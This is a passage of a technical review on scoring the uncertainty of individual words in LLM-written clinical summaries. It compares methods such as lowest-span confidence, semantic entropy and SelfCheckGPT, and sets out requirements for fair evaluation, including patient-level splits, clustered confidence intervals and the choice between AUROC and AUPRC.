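A single improbable token affects this score less, but a run of them still changes it noticeably. The method also takes little compute, because it needs only the token probabilities from one pass. Qiao and colleagues tested it on four sets of general questions with short answers. Software labelled an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. The table shows the AUROC, on a scale of 100, for two of the six models.

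| Model | Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | 71.7 | 82.5 | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Lowest Span Confidence | 74.8 | 83.3 | 69.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Perplexity | 72.0 | 82.4 | 34.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Lowest Span Confidence | 75.2 | 83.6 | 48.3 | 77.5 |

Lowest Span Confidence beats perplexity everywhere in the table, but only by about one point on TriviaQA. Dilution alone can't explain the largest gains, which are on SQuAD. Dilution pushes an AUROC towards 50, but perplexity's AUROC fell well below 50, which means that wrong answers tended to look more probable than right ones. The reason may be that some wrong answers repeat words from the question, which are easy to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the name of some mountains did this and never gave the name.

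Widening the window beyond one token adds little. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, a one-token window, which is just the minimum probability, scored 74, while three tokens scored 75 and eight scored 72. The differences were larger on SQuAD, where the same windows scored 65, 69 and 61. For Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA, one token did slightly better than three. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the lowest point, and a window of eight tokens already brings back some of the dilution.

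Related methods differ in how much text they average. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the least confident stretches in long solutions to mathematics and science problems, and uses them to discard bad solutions before a majority vote. Its windows are 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long. A typical patient summary is several times shorter than that, so its score would again be an average of the whole text. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) averages only the highest token scores, wherever they occur. Its tests include a set of questions about medical records, but it also gives each answer a single score.

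None of these results shows that a lowest-point score works on clinical summaries. A short answer often contains only one fact, so its least certain point is probably in that fact. A summary contains dozens of facts and many free choices of wording, any of which can produce the lowest score. In the model above, longer summaries look worse even when they are correct, because the highest score among the sound tokens is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in a text of 145 tokens and 3.1 in one of 600. Gupta and colleagues tried the minimum and other quantiles of the token scores (a quantile is the value below which a given share of the scores falls), and no fixed quantile worked best on every dataset.

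The closest clinical evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who scored each token by averaging entropy over a nine-token window. On the doctor-written summaries, these scores reached an AUPRC of at most 0.13, compared with about 0.07 for random scores. Entropy differs from the probability of the written token, so this does not directly test Lowest Span Confidence, but it gives little reason to expect local averaging to be enough.

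A minimum also reflects only the least probable token. If a summary has a wrong dose and a wrong side of the body, the score depends on whichever error is less probable, and correcting the other leaves it unchanged. Software that shows the reader where the minimum is, and then the second and third most suspicious tokens, is using token-level scores. In the model with one error and 145 tokens, the most suspicious token is the wrong one about four times in five.

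### What a reader learns from a flag

The doctor-written summaries contain an average of 2.86 unsupported spans each. If these spans occurred independently and at the same rate in every summary, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, and about 6% of the summaries (e^−2.86) would have none. A perfect whole-summary score, one that flagged exactly the summaries with unsupported text, would then flag the other 94%. A reader who assumed that every summary contains unsupported text would do nearly as well.

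The true share of clean summaries is probably somewhat higher, because the errors are unevenly spread across summaries. The annotators' counts have a standard deviation of 2.12, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean has one of 1.69. Under a negative binomial distribution, which allows for clustering, the estimated share is about 10%. For the generated summaries, which have a mean of 1.14 errors and a standard deviation of 1.70, the estimate is about 50% under the negative binomial and 32% under the Poisson.

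The argument is therefore weaker for models that write better summaries. GPT-4 without examples averaged 0.45 unsupported spans per summary, so by the Poisson calculation roughly 64% of its summaries would have none. A perfect flag would let readers skip checking most of its summaries. But dilution is worse for these models, because a flawed summary is more likely to contain only one short error.

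How many summaries to flag also depends on what the flag is for. In the Dutch trial, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the reviewers only partly trusted 11.6% of the LLM's summaries and rejected 3.1%. One reliable score per summary could help a hospital withhold or regenerate those 3.1%, or help a researcher compare writing models.

A clinician who has to correct a summary needs to know where the error is. When 94% of summaries have a problem, learning whether a particular summary has one gives about 0.3 bits of information on average. Identifying one token among 145 takes log₂ 145, or 7.2 bits. Without the error's location, the clinician has to compare the whole summary with the record.

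## Why does comparing repeated samples not find the wrong word?

Another way to find doubtful statements is to have a model write the text several times and compare the versions. LLM software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the model has a firm basis for a fact, the fact should appear in every version, while guesses should vary. This works well for questions with short answers, but patient summaries are much longer, and two good summaries of the same record can differ in dozens of harmless ways.

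### How semantic entropy works

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In one of their examples, an LLM is repeatedly given the same prompt asking for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

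The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in the main experiments).
2. A second model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

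Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c), summed over every group c

P(c) is the group's share of the total probability. If the token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of the method uses each group's share of the samples instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well. The table shows the discrete version applied to three invented sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers to the sotorasib question | Groups | Semantic entropy |
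|---|---|---|
| All name G12C, in ten different wordings | 1 | 0 |
| Six name G12C and four name G12D | 2 | 0.67 |
| Each names a different target | 10 | 2.30 |

The last value, ln 10, is the highest possible with ten samples, because they can form at most ten groups.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic, and the answers were about a sentence long.

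In these tests, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. An LLM that summarises a hospital stay, by contrast, always has the record in its prompt. The errors it still makes may be of a different kind, so the 0.790 result is a poor guide to how well the method would work on summaries.

Sampling also does well on some medical questions. Ren and colleagues turned 181 medical exam cases from MedQA into open-ended questions, so the model had to name the diagnosis itself. On these cases, methods that compare samples separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence did. With Llama 3.1, confidence based on semantic entropy also rose with accuracy as the researchers revealed more of each case, with a correlation of 0.90 across six amounts of information.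 On two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, the correlations were only 0.72 and 0.51, and neither was statistically significant. Six data points are very few, but the method suits some medical data better than others. It fits a single question with a short answer best, such as a diagnosis.

### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy probes

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares samples without grouping them. It checks a sentence from the original text against 20 new samples and scores the sentence by the share of samples that don't support it. The method handles long texts better than semantic entropy does, because it doesn't require deciding whether two whole texts mean the same thing.

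Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. The articles averaged 185 tokens, slightly more than a typical patient summary. The table shows the AUPRC, out of 100, for two tasks. The harder task was to find sentences with major errors, excluding articles that were completely made up.

| Score | Any error | Major errors only |
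|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's own average surprisal | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an LLM as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 |

Here, 73% of the sentences contained at least one error, a far higher rate than in clinical summaries. Each sentence receives a single score, and Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can mix true and false information. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual facts.

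A simpler variant comes closer to scoring words. It counts how often each word occurs in the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word, which gave an AUPRC of 85.6 for detecting any error. In a patient summary, it could easily miss a wrong "left" because other samples might contain "when you left the hospital". It could also flag a correct "lung infection" if all the other samples had "pneumonia".

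Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With the LLM as judge, the AUPRC for major errors rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Most LLM output has no such reference text, but a clinical summary always has its source record. Comparing the summary with that record may well work better than comparing it with more of the model's own writing.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided most of it by training a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, a list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, calculated the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The classifier learned to predict this label from the hidden state at the end of the question or of the answer, so it needs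 no extra samples once trained.

These probes beat probes trained directly on right and wrong answers by 7.7 to 10.5 AUROC points for three small models, on question sets not used for training. They did not perform as well as full semantic entropy. They give one score per answer, and their training labels come from grouping whole answers, so they are likely to miss whatever the grouping misses.

In one experiment by Kossen and colleagues, giving Llama 2 7B a passage that contained the answer to each trivia question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50.

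### Ten summaries, ten groups

Grouping becomes much harder when the samples are whole summaries. Suppose that a summary involves 30 choices about which details to include and how precisely to state them, and that any two samples agree on each choice with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that two summaries have the same meaning is then 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten samples make 45 pairs, so the chance that even one pair matches is only about 5%. Otherwise, the ten samples form ten groups and the discrete semantic entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. An unsupported dose adds one more difference but cannot raise the score.

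*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found signs of this problem even in very short texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers averaged about four words, the number of groups rose with answer length on one question set, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The paper also points out that the original version of semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, doesn't solve the problem. When every group contains one sample, it measures only the probabilities of whole texts, not their meaning.

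Some differences that split groups are trivial. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter description doesn't entail the longer one, so the test treats them as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues report that the method also separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. Patient summaries contain many such differences. One version might mention a "CT scan of your head" and another just a "scan".

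A looser test would put more summaries in the same group, but it could hide the error. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser test that accepts two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, "You had a mild pneumonia" and "You had pneumonia" count as equivalent, because the first entails the second. If "mild" is unsupported and only one of ten samples includes it, all ten can still end up in the same group, with an entropy of zero. The same can happen with "increase your metformin" and "increase your metformin to 1000 mg" when the dose is unsupported.

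Two different doses contradict each other, so even the looser rule should separate them if the entailment model detects the difference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* that general entailment models often have trouble with subtle distinctions in radiology, but they give no error rate. Methods that group texts by similarity have a related problem, since "left lung" and "right lung" are similar phrases. *HEDGE* (2025), which groups answers to questions about images, checks for contradictions to keep opposites apart.

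There may also be no single correct way to group the answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), which uses GPT-5-mini to group open-ended medical answers, describes the task as "inherently underdetermined" because the right grouping depends on the phrasing and the level of abstraction. A reasonable grouping may be good enough for a short answer, but the score for a summary with one wrong word depends on whether the grouping treats that word as important.

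Nguyen and colleagues propose replacing the groups with degrees of similarity. For n samples, their score is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ )

where f measures how similar two samples are and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. This score can still vary when all the samples differ. It beat semantic entropy on two summarisation datasets, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on outputs of more than one sentence. In a long summary, one changed dose would barely affect the similarity between two versions, so the error would again be diluted.

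### Errors that repeat in every sample

Even perfect grouping can't reveal an error that every sample contains. If the model writes the unsupported metformin dose of 1000 mg in all ten summaries, the samples agree on the dose, so it looks certain. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors like this.

Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem in diagnosis. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, so the model's answers should vary. But a model that has seen many more cases of flu may answer "flu" nearly every time. Agreement between samples then reflects how common flu was in the training data, and is weak evidence of what this patient has.

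Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well existing methods detect errors that a model repeats across samples. For each wrong answer to a trivia or science question, they drew 15 more samples. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

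| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy does poorly almost by definition, since an error repeated in every sample has an entropy of about zero. The token probability result is more informative because it shows that these errors also tend to have normal probabilities within a single answer.

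Larger models do not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this also holds for newer models, comparing samples will catch a shrinking share of errors.

A second model may help, because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the hidden states of a second model as that model read the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used only Qwen's own.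 This is encouraging for methods that score text with a model that did not write it, though these answers were short and the classifiers needed labelled examples.

### When the summary already exists

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a prompt vary. If a hospital already has a summary and a scoring model writes ten new ones from the same record, the entropy of the new ones doesn't depend on the existing summary. Changing "left" to "right" in the existing summary wouldn't change the score.

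Hegselmann's data include five generated summaries for each record. With the same scoring model, prompt and samples, all five would receive the same semantic entropy, even though the set-ups that wrote them ranged from 0.40 to 2.60 unsupported spans per summary.

To apply the method to existing text, Xiao and colleagues had the scoring model explain each sentence of a summary ten times and measured the semantic entropy of the explanations. The AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.64. The entropy of these explanations measures something different from the original method. "You had a mild pneumonia" is easy to explain consistently, whether or not the record supports "mild".

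SelfCheckGPT is easier to adapt because it compares an existing sentence with new samples. The scoring model could write 20 summaries of the record, and software could check whether they support each sentence of the existing summary. But a summary leaves out most of the record, so a detail missing from the new summaries may be unsupported by the record, or the new summaries may have omitted it. The check would also measure agreement between the scoring model and the model that wrote the original summary, and the new summaries can contain errors too.

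Token probabilities from a different model also detected errors poorly in Manakul's experiment. When LLaMA 30B scored articles written by GPT-3, its average surprisal had an AUPRC of 75.4 for detecting any error, close to the 73.0 expected from random guessing. GPT-3's own surprisal reached 83.2. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models have different writing styles, so a model can assign a low probability to even a common word if it would have phrased the sentence differently.

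### Repeated sampling for radiology reports

In the closest clinical application, Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied two models that write reports from chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a model wrote an original report and ten more samples. The researchers avoided entailment models, partly because GPT-4 would have needed about 27 seconds per comparison. Instead, they used RadGraph, a program that extracts the body parts and findings from each sentence and labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain. A sentence's uncertainty is the share of its labelled terms missing from a sample, averaged over the ten samples.

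For whole reports, the researchers used GREEN, which compares two reports by counting matching findings and errors. A report's uncertainty is 1 minus its average GREEN score against the samples. To test both scores, they compared the original reports with radiologists' reports.

| Result | RaDialog | CheXpertPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a report's uncertainty and its quality (GREEN) | −0.53 | −0.47 |
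| Improvement in quality after rejecting the most uncertain 20% of reports | 10% | 9.2% |
| Most uncertain sentence is also the least accurate | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Least uncertain sentence is also the most accurate | 59.1% | 59.6% |

The method correlated more strongly with report quality than simpler measures such as the entropy of whole reports, which had a correlation of −0.33 for RaDialog. Part of this advantage may come from using GREEN to measure both uncertainty and quality. With RadCliQ as the quality measure instead, the method still did better for RaDialog, with a correlation of −0.41 compared with −0.28 for entropy.

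The 82.9% figure needs more caution. RadGraph also measured the accuracy of each sentence, so its mistakes can affect both sides of the comparison. Some sentences contain nothing that RadGraph can extract. Wang and colleagues gave these the highest possible uncertainty and the lowest possible accuracy, because they usually refer to earlier examinations that never took place. This rule makes uncertainty and accuracy match for those sentences, which may have raised the figure.

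The lower figure, 59.1%, means low uncertainty is a less reliable sign of accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sentences that are wrong but consistent across samples. Uncertainty was also almost unrelated to quality in reports about a collapsed lung, with a correlation of −0.08. They suspect this is because the training data contained too few such cases.

The method can direct a radiologist to a sentence, but it can't show which word is wrong. If a sentence has four labelled terms and one of them appears in no sample, the sentence's uncertainty may be only 0.25. A harmless difference in wording can score much higher. In one of the paper's illustrations, "The cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are unremarkable" has an uncertainty of 0.775, while a sample describes the heart's outline as "normal in size". Software could score each term separately, but it would still count different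 wording as different facts.

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the most uncertain sentences. Removing 13% of all sentences raised the share of correct terms in RaDialog's reports from 21.5% to 22.9%, but lowered the share of the radiologists' terms that the reports covered from 18.0% to 17.2%. They concluded that deleting whole sentences is too coarse, because one sentence often contains several clinical claims.

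### Splitting the text into claims

Farquhar and colleagues anticipated the problem with long texts. They note that regenerating a biography sentence by sentence doesn't work, because one version may describe the person's family where another describes their profession. Their solution is to test each fact separately:

1. An LLM splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
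3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. Software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested its method on 21 biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, even when GPT-4 first saw several alternative answers. The paper suggests that the method could be adapted similarly for summarisation.

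This addresses the problem of ten groups well, because a question such as "How severe was the pneumonia?" has a short answer, and answers that differ only in wording are easy to group. The calculation includes the original claim, so the score also depends on the text under review, and the method could test a summary that another model or a doctor wrote.

Farquhar and colleagues identify the questions as the main source of errors, because they sometimes miss obvious aspects of a claim. Suppose the claim is "You had a mild pneumonia", and only one of the six questions asks about severity. If that question gets four different answers and the other five get consistent ones, the average entropy is ln 4 / 6, or 0.23, compared with a maximum of 1.39. Averaging across questions again dilutes the uncertainty about the unsupported "mild". Splitting off "The pneumonia was mild" as a separate claim would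 help. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, at about 20 model calls per claim before any entailment checks.

For a clinical summary, the model would presumably answer the questions with the record in its prompt. If the record doesn't give the severity, the best answer is "not provided". Farquhar and colleagues treat a question as maximally uncertain if more than half of its answers contain phrases like this, a rule they added because GPT-4 often declined to answer. Applied to summaries, the rule would flag "mild" even if all the answers agreed that the severity was not provided. The flag would then depend on what the record leaves out rather than on variation between samples.

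## What does a fair test of word-level scores require?

Hegselmann's annotated summaries make it possible to test a score for every word. However, choices that hardly affect whole-text results, such as the tokenizer, can change token-level results a lot. The table lists eight requirements and the mistake each one prevents.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, stored as character positions | grading a detector against another model's opinion, or against labels that shift with the tokenizer |
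| Different patients in the training and test data | rewarding a detector for recognising a record |
| Confidence intervals from resampling whole records | treating thousands of related tokens as independent evidence |
| Precision and false alarms as well as AUROC | praising a detector that floods the reader with false flags |
| Results for spans as well as tokens | counting a long drug name five times and "mild" once |
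| Calibration checks on the high scores | trusting probabilities that are wrong where a reader would act on them |
| Results by error type and severity | hiding missed doses behind easier finds |
| Baselines with the same information | crediting a new signal for what the labels or the record contributed |

### Expert labels, stored by character

Labels should give the character positions where each unsupported span starts and ends, as Hegselmann's do, because these positions don't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Software can then work out which of a model's tokens fall inside the span.

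The choice of tokenizer still affects the results. Suppose "acetaminophen" is the only unsupported word in a summary. If a tokenizer splits it into five tokens and the whole summary into 145, the prevalence of unsupported tokens is 3.4%. If another tokenizer keeps the word whole and treats the rest of the text the same way, the summary has 141 tokens and the prevalence is 0.7%. The AUPRC of random scores falls from 0.034 to 0.007, although the text and the error are the same. Researchers should report the prevalence for each tokenizer, or convert token scores to word scores before they compare models.

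The conversion needs a fixed rule for tokens that cross the edge of a span, for example when a tokenizer attaches a space to the following word. The tagged text must also match the original exactly. When GPT-4 tagged errors for Hegselmann and colleagues, it sometimes corrected typos in the text it was copying.

LLMs can label summaries much more cheaply than experts, but the labels can depend heavily on which LLM produces them. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) presents ClinTrust, a system that uses 26 features, such as numerical accuracy, to predict whether a whole clinical summary is reliable. Four open-source LLMs wrote 2,000 summaries from MIMIC-IV records. Codex-GPT-5 provided the labels, and two board-certified physicians reviewed 200 summaries. The LLM Phi-4 was a third judge.

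| Source of the labels | Summaries labelled problematic |
|---|---|
| Codex-GPT-5 | 93.4% |
| Physicians | 59.5% |
| Phi-4 | 10.5% |

Agreement between pairs of sources was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.009 to 0.151 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The different rejection rates explain some of this. If one judge rejects 93.4% of the summaries and another rejects 10.5%, kappa can't exceed about 0.02, even if both rank the summaries in the same order. The judges may therefore differ mainly in how strict they are. Phi-4 also wrote some of the summaries, which may partly explain why it was so lenient.

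ClinTrust's results depended on who supplied the labels. Its AUROC was 0.846 against Codex-GPT-5's labels (95% interval 0.788 to 0.896), but only 0.695 against the physicians' (0.619 to 0.768). A developer with only the LLM's labels would have reported the higher figure. Word-level labels leave even more room for disagreement, because the judge also has to decide where each error starts and ends.

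LLMs can still save experts time if a person checks their work. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to transfer true-or-false labels from short facts to the matching names and phrases in a biography, then corrected the results by hand. Another shortcut is to plant errors in a correct text, which gives their exact positions. But Yeh and colleagues warn that planted errors can be unrealistic.

### Keeping each patient on one side

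A detector that learns from labelled examples needs separate test data. The generated set makes this difficult because it has five summaries of each of its 20 records. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 80 summaries to training and 20 to testing. For any test summary, an average of 3.2 of the other four summaries of the same record end up in the training data. The chance that none of them do is

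(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.1%.

Summaries of the same hospital stay mention the same diagnoses and drugs, and different LLMs may make the same mistake about them. A detector could then do well on the test set by memorizing which phrases were unsupported in training, which would not help with a new patient. Keeping all summaries of a record together in either the training set or the test set prevents this. Xiao and colleagues instead split their data by pairs of BHC and summary.

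MIMIC-IV-Note has about 2.3 notes per patient, and two notes about the same patient can repeat the same medical history, so it is safest to split the data by patient.

An 80/20 split by record leaves only four records for testing, with about 23 unsupported spans. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the records into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once.

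Thresholds and other settings must also be chosen without using the test data. Hegselmann and colleagues designed their GPT-4 prompt using ten additional examples from the annotators' training. Yeh and colleagues report the best F1 over all possible thresholds, which can only be found using the test labels. A user choosing a threshold in advance would probably do worse.

### Counting records instead of tokens

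The 100 generated summaries, at 145 tokens each, contain about 14,500 tokens. These provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would. *CORTEX* (2026), which detects unsupported tokens in answers based on retrieved documents, notes that neighbouring tokens in a marked span usually have the same label. Summaries of the same record also resemble one another.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, describes a standard measure of this problem called the design effect:

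DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of tokens per record, about 725, and ρ is the correlation between tokens from the same record. Dividing the number of tokens by DEFF gives the number of independent tokens that would estimate an average equally well. The values of ρ in the table are invented.

| ρ | DEFF | Equivalent independent tokens | Standard error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
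| 0 | 1 | 14,500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 1,760 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 37.2 | 390 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 725 | 20 | 26.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard error almost three times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data and adjust for it.

The formula applies to averages, so it isn't exact for AUROC or AUPRC. For those, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole records:

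1. Draw 20 records at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the summaries and tokens of each drawn record, and calculate the metric.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

*evalci* (2026) is a software library that resamples whole clusters this way. To compare two detectors, a researcher can calculate the difference between their scores in each resample, so that both are scored on the same easy and difficult records. Comparing nine methods with each other takes 36 tests. Even if all nine were equally good, 1.8 of those tests on average would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The library can correct for the number of comparisons.

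Twenty records are few even for these methods. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for clustered standard errors is about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard confidence intervals fail on small, clustered test sets, and discusses Bayesian models that account for the clusters. Generating more summaries of the same 20 records would help little. The doctor-written set is more informative because it has 100 records.

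### Precision when errors are rare

A detector can separate tokens well and still produce mostly false alarms. In a 145-token summary with a prevalence of 2.05%, about 3 tokens are unsupported and 142 are supported. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unsupported tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones:

- true flags: 0.80 × 2.97 = 2.4
- false flags: 0.05 × 142.03 = 7.1
- precision: 2.4 / (2.4 + 7.1) = 25%

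Three out of four flags are wrong, yet this detector has an AUROC of 0.96 if the scores of supported and unsupported tokens are normally distributed with the same spread. The next table shows how precision changes with prevalence and the false-alarm rate if the detector still catches 80% of unsupported tokens.

| Prevalence | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
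| 2.05% (LLM-written) | 5% | 2.4 | 7.1 | 25% |
| 2.05% (LLM-written) | 1% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 7.33% (doctor-written) | 5% | 8.5 | 6.7 | 56% |
| 7.33% (doctor-written) | 1% | 8.5 | 1.3 | 86% |

Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching additional errors does. At a prevalence of 2.05% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a detector that caught every unsupported token would have a precision of only 29%.

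### AUROC or AUPRC?

Xiao and colleagues use AUPRC as their main metric because, they argue, the large number of supported tokens inflates AUROC. AUROC can be high while precision is low, but a large number of supported tokens doesn't by itself raise AUROC. If every supported token appeared twice, the chance that an unsupported token outscores a supported one would stay the same. AUROC does rise if many of the supported tokens are easy to recognise, such as the "onia" in "pneumonia". Similarly, Yeh and colleagues prefer AUPRC because many correct items are uninformative words such as prepositions.

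McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better when positive cases are rare. They found 424 papers that state this rule. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only sources that don't make the claim. Their own analysis starts from two formulas:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

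Here, t is the score of a randomly chosen unsupported token, and E is the average over all such tokens. FPR(t) is the share of supported tokens that score above t, P(score > t) is the share of all tokens that do, and π is the prevalence. Few tokens have very high scores, so dividing by P(score > t) gives more weight to false alarms at the top of the ranking.

For example, a detector might rank ten tokens and place the two unsupported ones second and ninth. It could then improve the ranking by moving either of them up one place.

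| Places of the unsupported tokens | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The two improvements raise AUROC equally, but the one at the top raises AUPRC much more. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the metric by how serious each kind of mistake is. They prefer AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a company selects molecules for expensive experiments. They prefer AUROC when misses are worse, as in cancer screening, and for general comparisons with no particular use in mind.

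Clinical summaries can fall into either category. A busy clinician who checks only the top few flags needs those flags to be right, which favours AUPRC. A hospital that wants to catch every wrong dose, and has staff to check the false alarms, is closer to the screening case.

McDermott and colleagues also show that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Choosing changes that improved AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it lowered the second group's AUROC. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and the bias tended to grow with the difference in rates. A developer who tuned a detector for AUPRC on a mix of doctor-written and LLM-written summaries could therefore improve it mostly for the doctors' text.

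These arguments undermine rarity as a reason to prefer AUPRC, but they don't make AUROC a good guide to a reader's workload. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early oesophageal cancer, notes that neither metric alone shows the burden of false alarms. A test should report both metrics, plus the precision and the number of false flags per summary at a recall chosen in advance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics for its own purposes and measures the highest recall a detector can reach while keeping the share of false flags below a limit.

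AUPRC values also need a reference point, so *CODE-II* (2025), a dataset of heart recordings, compares each one with the prevalence, which is the AUPRC expected from random scores. An AUPRC of 0.15 is 7.3 times the random value for the LLM-written summaries but only twice the random value for the doctor-written ones. The highest possible ratio also differs, at about 49 for the first set and 14 for the second. The method of calculation also matters. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) adds up the area in steps, because straight lines between the points of the curve overestimate it.

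F1 has a similar problem. If a share π of the items is hallucinated, flagging every item gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). In Yeh's biographies, 15% of the items were hallucinated, so flagging them all scores 0.26. One of the five methods in the study did no better, with a best F1 of 0.26 at a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.15.

Finally, a metric that pools the tokens of all summaries can score a detector above chance even if it can't locate errors within a summary. Suppose half of the summaries contain errors, and a detector gives every token in those summaries a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. If the summaries are equally long and errors are rare, its pooled AUROC is about 0.75. Within each flawed summary, its AUROC is 0.5, or chance, because every token has the same score. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports AUROC both for the whole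 dataset and for each response. The per-response figure is more relevant to someone reading a single summary.

### Matching spans

Token metrics give long errors more weight. If a summary contains a wrong five-token diagnosis and an unsupported "mild", a detector that finds only the diagnosis catches 83% of the unsupported tokens but only half of the errors. A test should therefore also count each error span once, which requires a rule for flags that only partly overlap the expert's mark.

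Three rules are commonly used to compare a flagged span with the expert's. Exact matching requires the same start and end. Partial matching gives some credit for any overlap, usually half. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters the two spans share by the total number they cover together. Suppose the expert marked "oral oxycodone" in the sentence "After the surgery, we transitioned you to oral oxycodone".

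| Detector's flag | Exact | Partial | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oral oxycodone" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "oxycodone" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
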